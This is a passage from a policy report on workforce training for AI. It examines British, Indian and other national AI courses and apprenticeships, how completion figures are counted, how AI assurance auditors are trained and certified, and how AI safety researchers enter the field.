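The clearest counterexample is England's apprenticeship for AI and automation practitioners, which takes 18 months and is at level 4, about the level of the first year of a degree. The government pays up to £18,000 for each apprentice's training and assessment. According to Skills England's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner*, apprentices could start from December 2025, and a revised assessment plan has applied to new apprentices since 22 May 2026.

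The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner (level 4)* lists 29 items of knowledge and 29 skills. By my count, six of the 58 are at least partly about testing a system. Apprentices learn where errors and bias come from and how to measure fairness, how to judge a system from test data, and how to apply testing methods more generally. They also learn to monitor a system over time for new biases, security weaknesses and drift, a gradual change that can make a model less accurate. The other two items are the skills of testing the workflows they build and using the results to improve them.

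Four more items come close to an auditor's work. Apprentices study how to document a model's decisions, carry out structured risk assessments and apply recognized assurance frameworks, and they must do some of this themselves. They also learn algorithmic impact assessment, which means working out in advance whom a system might harm. In this apprenticeship, that includes using workforce data to check whether a new system would disadvantage some groups of employees.

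Ten of the 58 items involve testing, assurance or impact assessment. If every item took the same amount of time, those ten would take about three of the 18 months. This is a crude estimate, but even a third of it would be many times longer than the whole American course.

Suppose a bank's apprentice helps to set up its loan chatbot. They could test it on sample questions, record the results, watch for a rise in errors and write up the risks. Of the five questions that separate safety capacity from general skill, the apprentice does well on four: they test the system, can follow a documented method, have access through their employer and produce something others can use. They do poorly on the fifth, independence, because they work for the bank and may have built the system themselves. The standard still expects apprentices to raise concerns confidently, even under pressure to deliver efficiencies.

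Most of the apprenticeship is still about putting AI to use. Apprentices look for tasks to automate, map how work gets done, set up tools, train colleagues and report the savings. The ten listed job titles include AI integration officer, process automation analyst and digital productivity consultant, but no evaluator or auditor. There is no item on red-teaming, and the closest is knowledge of how to find a system's vulnerabilities, as part of governance. Graduates would mainly be trained to deploy AI but would also know how to test it, and they would probably need much less extra training to become evaluators than people with a foundation badge.

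The government also offers shorter apprenticeship units of one to 16 weeks for adults already at work. The UK government's *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers* describes both the apprenticeships and the free courses as giving the workforce the skills to "effectively adopt AI".

At degree level, Britain is paying for new courses without asking for any on testing. Innovate UK's *TechLocal AI Professional Degree and Traineeship Accelerator* sets out the rules for a £7.8 million competition to create courses and traineeships at bachelor's and master's level. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *TechLocal*, £5 million is for courses and £2.8 million for traineeships and other placements. Applicants can request £100,000 to £300,000 per project, so the full £7.8 million would fund at least 26 projects.

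Under the criteria, at least 90% of participants must get work experience, employers must be closely involved, and applicants must explain how they will recruit more women. Funded projects must report on job outcomes, women's participation and the involvement of small firms. The criteria don't mention AI safety, auditing or the testing of AI systems.

A university could still propose a degree in AI evaluation. One of the competition's themes is helping AI graduates into advanced roles where skills are scarce, which would fit evaluators well. Projects could not start before July 2026, so the courses may cover more testing than the criteria suggest. But an applicant who offered to train evaluators would get no particular credit and would have to find local employers willing to take them on.

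Government-funded scholars at the University of Bristol can choose from four new master's degrees in AI, engineering with AI, AI for business, and AI for medicine and health. The university says students will develop a critical understanding of AI's limitations, its effects on society and the environment, and its ethical challenges. Students might learn a good deal about testing in the technical modules, since anyone who trains a model has to measure how well it works. Whether they learn to test other people's systems depends on the modules and projects they choose.

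These examples are all British, and advanced programs elsewhere may differ. Singapore has an AI apprenticeship, India funds AI fellowships, and China has introduced AI requirements in schools and universities. Any of these could include testing or audit, and a fellow who spends years on research has far more time to learn these skills than someone taking a short literacy course.

### The dispute over vendor-written courses

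Many critics of the British program worry more about who wrote its courses than about what it leaves out. Program partners Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft developed some of the free courses, and a course is a good way for a company to introduce customers to its products.

The government's online AI Skills Hub lists more than 590 courses, and about 60% of them charge a fee, according to *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026) in the education newspaper FE Week. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supply 137 courses, all but four of them free. These figures imply that the three companies supply more than half of the hub's free courses. One free beginner course, Gemini for Google Workspace, is named after a Google product.

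Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, told Patel that the hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". Pember also couldn't see how the courses related to national standards for digital skills. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel of the consultancy Behave told the business magazine Raconteur that vendors could end up "teaching people to use products, not principles". Dobra-Kiel thinks vendors should contribute to the curriculum, because the courses need their practical knowledge, but shouldn't control it.

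Understanding why chatbots invent facts is useful with any chatbot, whereas someone who learns one company's menus may have to start again after changing jobs. Stephan Reiff-Marganiec, head of computing and engineering at the University of Derby, wants users to understand what AI tools do with their data and how to control it. A company that benefits from having more data may not be the best one to teach this.

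Skills England says it assessed the AI Skills Boost courses against its benchmark before including them. This should stop a company from presenting a product demonstration as a full course, since a demonstration would probably leave out the risks. The assessment doesn't guarantee much depth, because the benchmark has no minimum hours. Skills England also developed the benchmark with industry experts, so companies had some influence over the standard as well as the courses.

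Commercial ties take other forms in North America. The American course suggests four competing chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so it doesn't push learners toward one AI company. But its last lesson refers them to an AI summit sponsored by Arist, which worked on the course with the Labor Department. The summit featured the motivational speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi. It appeared to be free, but Castleman and colleagues wondered what paid products might follow. They also suspect that AI wrote some of the course, which could explain its contradictions about privacy. Their main evidence is a detection tool they don't fully trust.

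In Canada, Amii's experts wrote the student course, but Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the college program behind it. Amii presents the course as general AI literacy that applies to any tool, and the course's published outcomes don't mention any Google product.

Vendor influence probably isn't why the courses omit testing. The Indian course comes from the government's AI mission and the Canadian one from a research institute, and neither includes testing. England's benchmark doesn't require it either, so if universities rewrote every British course to meet that benchmark, learners might hear more about principles and less about Gemini, but they still wouldn't have to test anything.

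The best defense of the courses is that they teach literacy and were never meant to train specialists. Amii calls its student course foundational by design. The American course is less than 1% as long as the 150-hour International Programme on AI Evaluation. Adding ten minutes on testing wouldn't produce an evaluator, and it might displace the lesson on checking answers, which nearly everyone needs.

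This defense seems right for the free courses, as long as nobody counts their graduates as able to do safety work, but it is weaker for the advanced programs. A government that pays for 18-month apprenticeships and master's degrees is already training specialists, and it could have some of those programs train evaluators without making the literacy courses any longer.

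## What the published results can and cannot show

Governments mostly report how many AI courses people have finished. To find out whether a program has produced evaluators, auditors or safety researchers, someone would have to track its participants into their later jobs. People enroll, complete the training, take an assessment, earn a certificate and find a job, which for a few might be testing AI or researching its safety. Some drop out at every step, so a count from an early step is only an upper limit for the later ones. Britain's headline figure is for completed courses. India has published figures as far as certificates for one of its training schemes. Neither government has reported how many people went on to test AI or research its safety.

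### Britain's million courses

On 28 January 2026, the British government announced that learners had completed 1,001,147 AI courses since the previous June. A worker who finished three courses was counted three times, so the number of people could be close to a million or less than half that. The government's explainer doesn't give the number of people or the average number of courses each person took, and it doesn't define a completion.

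The total also covers far more than the free beginner courses. Eleven companies supplied figures: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. They counted all their AI courses, from basic literacy to data science and machine learning engineering, including courses taken by their own employees. A Google engineer who took an internal course on machine learning therefore adds as much to the total as a bookkeeper who spent 20 minutes learning to draft letters with a chatbot. The total also includes courses from One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. The civil service has roughly half a million staff, so the drive alone could account for a large share of the total.

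The government says it can't share a breakdown by company or course because the information is commercially sensitive. A breakdown would help because someone who has finished an advanced machine learning course is much closer to becoming an evaluator than someone who has learned to write prompts. If 5% of completions were for advanced courses, about 50,000 would be worth following up, compared with about 1,000 if the share were 0.1%.

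The government launched its AI foundations badge when it announced the total, so few if any of these courses can have led to the badge. According to techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, 14 courses on the government's AI Skills Hub lead to it.

The Hub had few users at that point. PwC UK (2026), the consultancy that designed it with the public agency Innovate UK, reported on the day of the announcement that just over 2,000 people had registered and started learning in seven months. That is one user for every 500 completed courses. Both figures can be right, because the companies also teach people on their own platforms. Even if each Hub user had finished ten courses, the Hub would account for only about 2% of the total. Google and Microsoft were already offering AI courses before the program began, so people would probably have completed some of the other courses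 without it.

Registrations rose quickly after the launch, then slowed. They had reached 55,952 by 19 March, according to a House of Lords answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 65,965 by 24 April, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 1,100 new learners a day in the first seven weeks and about 280 a day in the next five. At the slower pace, the Hub would add about 100,000 people a year, or 1% of the 10 million target. Almost all the rest would have to come from courses that the partners run and count themselves.

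Members of both Houses of Parliament have asked for better numbers. In March, a member of the Lords asked how many users had completed a course through the Hub, and the government gave the number of registrations instead. In April, an MP asked how many individuals had taken courses, but the government didn't reply before the parliamentary session ended, as Parallel Parliament records. In May, an MP asked again, and asked how the department counts those individuals. The minister gave the latest number of registrations and repeated the figure of over a million courses, but didn't explain how the department counts individuals.

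Three days after that answer, the technology secretary gave a higher total in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), saying that the program had delivered 1.7 million courses as of April. Enterprise Nation (2026), a small-business network that had just joined as a partner, described the same 1.7 million as "completed". Ministers had also used "delivered" for the first million, so the two words probably refer to the same measure, although "delivered" could include unfinished courses.

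Whether Britain is on track to meet its target depends on how many courses each person takes. The partners seem to have added about 700,000 courses between January and April. If they keep adding that many every three months and every course goes to a different person, the program will reach 10 million people in spring 2029. If people take two courses on average, it will take until late 2032.

The government's economic forecast has the same problem. It multiplies an assumed 1% increase in each trained worker's output, or about £770 a year, by 10 million workers to get more than £7.5 billion. If the program stopped at 10 million courses and people took two each, the gain would be half as large. The explainer calls the forecast highly uncertain.

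Britain has had trouble with this kind of count before. In 2020, the Department for Education launched the Skills Toolkit, a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. According to Patel, its published figures counted some web hits as registrations and some visitors as completing a course after three minutes on a page. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department paused publication, and the site closed after two years. There is no evidence that the AI figures have the same faults, but nobody outside the program can check without a definition of a completion.

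A program can easily count people if it gives each of them something. Malta offers a free one-year subscription to ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot to anyone who completes its national AI course. BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete AI for Everyone programme since its launch* could therefore report the number of people who finished, roughly 3% of the population. That number doesn't show what they learned, and the subscription gives them a good reason to rush through the course.

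### What Britain plans to measure

The British government plans to look beyond course numbers. In the Lords answer, it promised to survey learners about their skills and employability, and to measure time saved, costs cut and AI adoption within organizations. These are sensible measures for a program meant to raise productivity, but they would not show whether a graduate had started testing AI systems unless the survey included a question about it.

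The free courses may also get less scrutiny than training the government pays for. The partners provide them at no cost to the government, which says in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that it "continues to track delivery". In the same answer, the government says it monitors and evaluates all the AI courses it funds, including apprenticeships and intensive courses called Skills Bootcamps. Most of those evaluations were still under way in April 2026.

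The figures for apprentices are already much better. About 500 people had started the 18-month AI and automation apprenticeship by April 2026, almost all of them since February, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). The same answer shows that 86% had worked for their employer for more than a year before they started. This is the British program most likely to produce people who can test AI, but nobody who takes the full 18 months can finish before mid-2027.

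When they do finish, their employment rate will probably be high and mean very little, because about 430 of the 500 already had a job with the same employer. It would be more useful to know how their work had changed, for instance whether an apprentice at a bank now spends two days a week testing its chatbot or has gone back to automating invoices.

### Where India's AI trainees drop out

India's most detailed figures come from Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY) 4.0, the latest version of the government's main short-term skills scheme. It prepares people for particular jobs and is separate from YUVA AI for ALL, the 4.5-hour literacy course. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) gives the scheme's totals for AI job training up to 30 June 2026. The losses in the table are calculated from those totals.

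| Step | People | Loss from previous step | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 53,449 | | 100% |
| Trained | 39,104 | 14,345 (26.8%) | 73.2% |
| Assessed | 28,345 | 10,759 (27.5%) | 53.0% |
| Certified | 25,466 | 2,879 (10.2%) | 47.6% |

Most of the losses occur before the assessment. By 30 June, more than a quarter of enrollees hadn't completed the training, and more than a quarter of those who had completed it hadn't taken the assessment. Some were probably still studying or waiting for a test date, so the final losses should be smaller. About 90% of those who took the assessment earned a certificate, which could mean that the training is good, the test is easy or weaker candidates don't take it.

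Certification also varies a lot between jobs:

| Job | Enrolled | Share certified | Certificates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data quality analyst | 15,469 | 31.9% | 4,900 |
| AI machine learning engineer | 8,986 | 62.0% | 5,600 |
| AI database administrator | 7,059 | | |
| AI DevOps engineer (releases software and keeps it running) | 4,962 | 71.9% | 3,600 |
| AI data scientist | 4,683 | 56.2% | 2,600 |
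| Other AI jobs | 12,290 | | |

Subtracting the four known groups from the total leaves about 8,800 certificates for the database administrators and the other jobs, equal to about 45% of the number of people enrolled in those groups.

None of the five named jobs is mainly about testing or auditing AI. Data quality analysts come closest, because they check the data a model learns from. Theirs is the most popular job but has by far the lowest certification rate of the four. As a result, the scheme has certified more machine learning engineers than data quality analysts, although about 6,500 fewer people enrolled to become engineers. Either a high dropout rate or a recent rush of new students who haven't had time to finish would explain this.

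The other 12,290 people must be spread over at least three jobs, since none of those jobs can have more candidates than data scientist, the fifth largest. One of them could involve testing or audit. If it had 4,000 candidates and 45% earned certificates, it would have produced 1,800 certified testers, more people than worked in the safety field in 2025. The certificates wouldn't show whether those people could do the work or find any. Machine learning engineers and data scientists are also plausible recruits, since they have to measure how well their own models perform.

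India's skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, told parliament in August that his ministry had not specifically assessed the demand for AI skills or the shortage of workers. Industry councils have done such studies for electronics, logistics and other sectors, according to IANS's *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0* (2026). Without one for AI, it is hard to tell whether 15,469 data quality analysts is too many or too few, and there is no basis for deciding how many evaluators to train.

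### What happens after the certificate

PMKVY 4.0 doesn't monitor whether its graduates find jobs. Chaudhary says this is because the scheme now aims to let trainees choose varied career paths. This is a fair criticism of placement rates, because someone who becomes a freelancer or goes back to college may have benefited from the training without being counted as a new employee.

But a scheme can record those careers too. India's Rural Self Employment Training Institutes track people who start working for themselves, and report that 4.5 million of their 6.2 million trainees have "settled" in self-employment, according to Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026).

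Earlier versions of PMKVY did track placements. They certified 11.1 million people and reported placing 2.44 million, or 22%. The true rate was probably higher, because the placement figure covers only the scheme's short-term training, while the certification figure seems to include its other parts.

Business Today's *PMKVY records just 7% placement rate, highlighting India’s skilling employment gap* (2026) gives a newer and much lower figure, with placements recorded for only 7% of the people the scheme trained. The article puts enrollment at about 3.54 million, far below the number certified under the earlier versions, so it presumably refers to PMKVY 4.0. If the government doesn't monitor placements, the 7% may include only the jobs that someone happened to report, so it is better to treat it as a minimum than as evidence that the other 93% found no job. The figure also covers every trade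 in the scheme, and the rate for AI jobs could be quite different.

A training program can raise its placement rate by hiring its own graduates, even if no other employer wants them, so a high rate still needs checking. Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme has claimed that more than 90% of its graduates find jobs. In a question published by the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how many of them had gone to work for AI Singapore, which runs the program, or its affiliates.

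This objection is weaker for safety capacity, because a graduate whom the program hires to test AI systems is still testing AI systems. The job itself matters more, and a placement rate doesn't show what it is. If two machine learning engineers joined a bank, one to build its chatbot and the other to look for the chatbot's failures, each would count as one placement.

### A rate of one in 10,000

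Mass training could be producing safety workers even if no published results show it. If only one in 10,000 trainees became a safety worker, a 10-million-person program would produce 1,000, nearly enough to double the 2025 field. At that rate, Britain's first 1.7 million courses would eventually produce at most 170. Many would need months or years of further training, so it would be too early to expect them in the field.

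Finding such rare graduates would take a very large survey. Suppose researchers find out what *n* randomly chosen graduates do now, and none of them works in safety. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough to reduce this chance to 5%. For small rates, this takes about 3/*p* graduates, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the researchers would need to trace about 30,000 people.

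| Graduates traced, with no safety workers found | Highest rate the survey can't rule out | Safety workers this would mean among 10 million graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

If one graduate in 10,000 worked in safety, an ordinary survey of 1,000 graduates would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Tracing all 25,466 of India's certified AI trainees would establish the rate for that group. But if none of them worked in safety, a similar program could still have a rate of up to about one in 8,500, so even a group that large isn't quite enough to rule out one in 10,000.

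Thirty thousand is also a minimum, because it would be enough only if the researchers traced everyone they picked. If only one graduate in ten replied, they would have to contact 300,000. The people who replied might not be typical, since people with new careers in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about an AI course.

Careless answers distort estimates more when the thing being counted is so rare. Suppose one respondent in 1,000 wrongly ticks a box for "I test AI systems", perhaps because they check a chatbot's answers at work. A survey of 30,000 would then find about 30 false cases and three real ones, and the estimate would be about eleven times too high. Researchers would have to check all 33 cases, which is manageable. Even then, three real cases would be consistent with about 200 to 2,900 safety workers among 10 million graduates.

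It would be much cheaper to ask people who already test AI or research its safety whether they took one of these courses than to trace the graduates. If a program had added 1,000 people to a field of 1,100, its graduates would make up nearly half of the enlarged field, and a random survey of 100 people in the field would almost certainly include some of them. Even if the program had added only 50, the same survey would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. Ruling out a rate that low by tracing graduates would require tracing about 600,000 people.

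This shortcut misses some people because nobody has a complete list of those who test AI. Testers at banks, hospitals and audit firms are the easiest to miss. They may also be the kind of safety worker a mass program is most likely to produce, since many of its graduates already work in places like these.

Neither survey would show whether the course caused anyone to change careers. Britain's total includes staff at Google and Microsoft, some of whom already build or test AI systems. If a few of them took an internal course and later moved to a safety team, the program could reach one in 10,000 without having changed anyone's career. To measure the program's effect, researchers would need to compare its graduates with similar people who hadn't taken a course. If the training doubled the rate from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, they would need about 470,000 people in each group for an 80%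 chance of detecting the difference.

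## How AI auditors and assurance staff are trained

AI auditors and assurance staff seem to come mostly from other professions, such as cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, and to learn the rest on the job. The best evidence is from Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has studied the AI assurance industry to help it grow. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes an industry of about 12,500 workers in which firms struggle to hire and there is no agreement on which skills the job requires. Workers can earn certificates, but in September 2025 none came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers are competent.

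### Who the 12,500 are

The British total is about eleven times the 2025 estimate for the entire AI safety field worldwide, but the two counts cover mostly different people. The safety estimate excludes firms that sell audits, while the British count excludes nonprofits, universities and research institutes. The British count also uses a much looser definition of the work.

The figure comes from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which put the workforce at 12,572 people in 524 firms:

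| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialized AI assurance companies | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which presumably sell assurance alongside other services | 182 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The first two groups employ 96% of the workers. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two or three each, so the total is presumably an estimate of assurance staff rather than all employees.

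DSIT doesn't say how the 96% divides between specialists and developers. The specialists produce about £360 million of the industry's £1.01 billion in output. If their share of the staff is the same, they employ about 4,500 people and the developers about 7,600. In that case, most of Britain's assurance staff work for companies that also make AI, so they aren't independent when they check their employer's products. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

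The total also mixes people who test AI with people who give advice, because it covers consulting, training and help with procedures as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. Most of the specialist firms are small, and a study by British regulators that DSIT cites found that smaller providers tend to offer hands-off audits of a company's governance. The number of people who test AI systems could therefore be far below 12,500.

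The minister's foreword to the roadmap counts 524 firms, but the introduction counts 161, which DSIT attributes to its own 2024 study. That study doesn't include the number 161, and no combination of its four groups adds up to it. DSIT doesn't explain the difference, but it describes the 161 firms as "UK-based" and the 524 as supplying assurance in the UK, so the smaller count may leave out foreign companies. The workforce figure covers the 524 firms.

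DSIT expects the industry to need many more people. If it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, its output will reach £6.53 billion by 2035. At today's output per worker, that would require about 81,000 people. Automation could reduce that number, and forecasts for such a young industry are unreliable, but even half the projected growth would more than triple the workforce.

### Learning on the job

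DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know and how they learn it. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, one speaker said, "There's no university course for this. It's all self-driven, self-paced learning."

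The Turing research found that all auditors need to understand AI risks, the relevant law, the industry they are auditing and the effects of AI on society. Auditors of governance also need more skill in leadership and strategy, while auditors who do technical assessments need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A former compliance manager and a former data scientist could both become AI auditors, but each would need to learn much of what the other already knows.

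Firms that train auditors in-house can tailor the training to each person and let them practice on real systems. But they need experienced auditors before they can train new ones, and a trainee's next employer may place little value on what they learned. According to DSIT, small firms have particular trouble attracting and keeping people with the right skills. They therefore risk paying for months of training and then losing the auditor to a larger competitor.

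Courses in cybersecurity, data science, software engineering and internal audit each cover part of an AI auditor's job. England's occupational standards, which set out what workers in a given job should know, also include many of the individual skills. But when the Turing Institute examined the standards, they didn't mention AI audit or explain which skills an auditor would have to combine. The newer AI and automation apprenticeship fills only part of that gap.

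DSIT is looking at how people already working in related fields could move into auditing, and doesn't include the free national AI courses among the possible routes. It plans to wait until someone has drawn up a full list of the skills auditors need before deciding whether their training needs more investment. Britain had already set a target of 10 million trained AI users before it worked out what to teach auditors.

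### The consortium that is defining the job

In June 2026, the government tasked a new AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with drawing up that list. BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts.

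The consortium has an initial term of one year. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its three main tasks as producing a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different assurance jobs, and an account of the information auditors need from clients. The third could help trained auditors as much as new ones, since companies often withhold data or don't know what an auditor will need. Until the skills framework exists, practitioners are, in techUK's words, "largely piecing it together themselves".

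BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the consortium should also recommend data standards, make the British framework compatible with those of other countries, and propose a path to a formally recognized profession. Alongside the code of ethics, the consortium should design a process for registering practitioners, probably with a public register.

By early December 2026, halfway through its first year, the consortium didn't appear to have published the code, the framework or the account of auditors' information needs. All three are due by the end of that first year, so they aren't necessarily late.

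Auditing will probably be the first specialty to get a professional certificate. DSIT points out that auditors have a particularly important role in checking AI systems independently, and that auditing is more mature than most other assurance work. Auditing is also easier to define than assurance as a whole, which can include anything from a training day to a bias test and would be hard to cover in one exam.

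Several members of the consortium have an interest in the outcome. BCS campaigned for professional registration and already offers a certificate in building AI ethically. BSI sells audits of algorithms, and UKAS accredits certifiers. Their experience is a good reason to include them, but more of the consortium's members set standards or certify compliance than buy audits. An industry advisory group under techUK should bring in some buyers.

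### What the private certificates test

Two of the main private certificates come from ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security specialists, and the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. ISACA's is for people who audit AI, and the IAPP's is for people who manage how organizations develop and use it.

| | ISACA: Advanced in AI Audit | IAPP: AI governance (AIGP) |
|---|---|---|
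| Entry | Current audit or accounting qualification | Non-members can buy the exam |
| Preparation | No required course | At least 30 hours of study advised |
| Exam | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | 100 questions in 2.75 hours |
| Exam fee | $459 for members, $599 for others | $649 for members, $799 for others |
| Must test a real AI system | No | No |

ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* requires candidates to be certified information systems auditors, certified internal auditors or certified public accountants. ISACA later accepted six more qualifications (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). Candidates should already know how to plan an audit, collect evidence and document their conclusions. The certificate is supposed to show that they can apply those skills to AI.

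Its exam covers 17 topics. One is techniques for testing AI, and another is audit testing and sampling. Most of the rest concern how an organization manages AI, including its policies, data, privacy and response to incidents. The guide also lists 23 tasks an AI auditor should be able to do. Only one is to evaluate algorithms and models, and its stated purpose is to make sure they fit the organization's objectives, policies and procedures.

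Candidates have an average of 100 seconds per question and can't use a calculator. Passing is better evidence that someone knows the theory than that they can do an audit. A multiple-choice question can test whether they know that a sample of ten answers is too small, but not whether they could choose a good sample from a bank chatbot's conversations about loans, mark the answers consistently and notice that the chatbot fails mainly on one type of loan.

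ISACA says in a brochure that the certificate is for people with "some technical experience with AI systems". But the candidate guide doesn't list proof of that experience among the steps to certification, so an accountant who had never tested an AI system could apparently qualify by studying for the exam.

The IAPP's exam is also a test of knowledge. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* describes the subject as responsible and ethical development, deployment and management of AI, and candidates can take the exam at home. The *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, though experienced people may need less. Thirty hours is a fifth of the length of the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which includes a practical project. It could be enough for a lawyer to learn which questions to ask about an AI product, but it wouldn't be enough to learn how to test one.

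ISACA's candidate guide lists four ISACA certificates as accredited by the American National Standards Institute, and the AI audit certificate isn't one of them. Employers therefore have less outside evidence of its quality, but new certificates take time to accredit, so this doesn't mean it is a bad one. Both certificates could still be useful in a team that includes someone who can test systems.

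### Auditors for the most advanced AI

Auditing a leading AI company requires more expertise than either exam covers. Brundage and colleagues say auditors need deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They don't expect one person, or even one organization, to have all of this expertise. A large accounting firm might supply the audit experience and hire a small AI testing group for the technical work, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

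People can also learn by working in such a team. An accountant could see how evaluators decide whether a test is valid, and the evaluators could see how an auditor follows up on a missing record. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining this on-the-job training with formal courses. They also recommend an accreditation program with several levels. The first would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could then add specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, so that newcomers could enter the field.

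Brundage and colleagues look to universities to increase the number of auditors quickly. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have much of the technical skill, and could do audits for additional income after some extra training. Universities seem a more realistic source of auditors for advanced AI than the national literacy courses, because someone who has run experiments for years has less to learn. But these auditors may not be fully independent, since a student who audits an AI company this year may want a job there next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, but admit that long ones could be impractical while there are so few experts.

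Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became standard. But the paper's proposals would also constrain those organizations. An official body would inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States.

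### Whether to certify auditors now

The main argument for professional certification is that customers currently have little way of telling a good AI auditor from a bad one. A recognized certificate would also give course providers a standard to teach to and newcomers a reason to pay for training. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced DSIT's market estimates, includes accreditation for assurance professionals among five types of policy that could help the industry grow.

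In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% said IT professionals in high-impact AI jobs should be registered and held to independent standards, according to the Engineering Council. BCS used the results to argue for registration. The survey is good evidence that people want accountable professionals, but respondents couldn't be expected to know whether anyone can yet write a sound exam for these professionals.

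One argument against early certification is that technical standards for AI are still developing and some of the available tools may be harmful. DSIT reported that the World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could lead to harm. An exam based on current practice could certify people for knowing how to use those measures.

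Certificates can also go out of date, because standards bodies take years to revise their standards while AI can change greatly in months. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may then focus on meeting formal requirements and miss the real risks. Making certification compulsory too early could also keep out capable people from unusual backgrounds, when the field already has too few independent auditors.

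These objections apply more to some kinds of certification than others. DSIT considered certifying the methods auditors use and accrediting the firms that employ them, but decided the market wasn't ready for either. A certified method is hard to update, and certifying it could suggest agreement among experts that doesn't exist. Getting certified can also be slow and expensive. A comparable process for cybersecurity products took an average of six months to a year, and many companies chose not to go through it. DSIT saw more near-term potential in certifying or registering people, who can keep learning after they qualify, although it thought setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature.

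Starting with voluntary certificates for individuals seems right, provided that the exam tests lasting skills. No matter how AI changes, auditors will need to choose samples, recognize weak evidence and report bad news. Examiners could test much of this now, without waiting for agreed standards. They could give each candidate a chatbot with several planted faults, then check which faults the candidate finds, how well they estimate the error rates and whether they claim more in their report than the evidence supports. This would cost more than a multiple-choice exam, and examiners would have to keep changing the faults so that candidates couldn't learn them in advance.

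Waiting also has drawbacks, because the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028 whether or not auditors have a recognized qualification by then. In the meantime, the industry could collect evidence on whether training makes auditors more reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If newly certified auditors disagreed as often as untrained ones, customers would have little reason to pay extra for the certificate.

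## How safety researchers are trained, and whether mass courses could supply them

AI safety researchers mostly train in small programs that pair them with someone who already does the work. The best-known programs reject at least nine in ten applicants, so a national course that sent these programs more beginners would probably add few researchers. The course might do more good by reaching experienced managers, engineers and security specialists, whom safety organizations find harder to hire.

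### From a first course to a job

Safety researchers usually take an open introductory course, then a technical bootcamp, then a fellowship with a research mentor before getting a job. BlueDot Impact, which offers a 30-hour introductory course, is the closest thing the field has to a mass program. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and reports more than 10,000 for 2026, though that may be a running total. At first it accepted most applicants. In 2022, it offered places to 342 of 450 and spent £440 per student.

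Bootcamps are more selective. A typical ML4Good camp lasts about nine days and gets 130 to 150 applications for around 20 places (ML4Good, 2026). Participants should already have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. A camp typically costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, is longer and more technical. Participants work in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. They build a language model from scratch, study what happens inside it, train other models by trial and error, and design tests of what a model can do. In summer 2026, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight already had some experience in AI safety.

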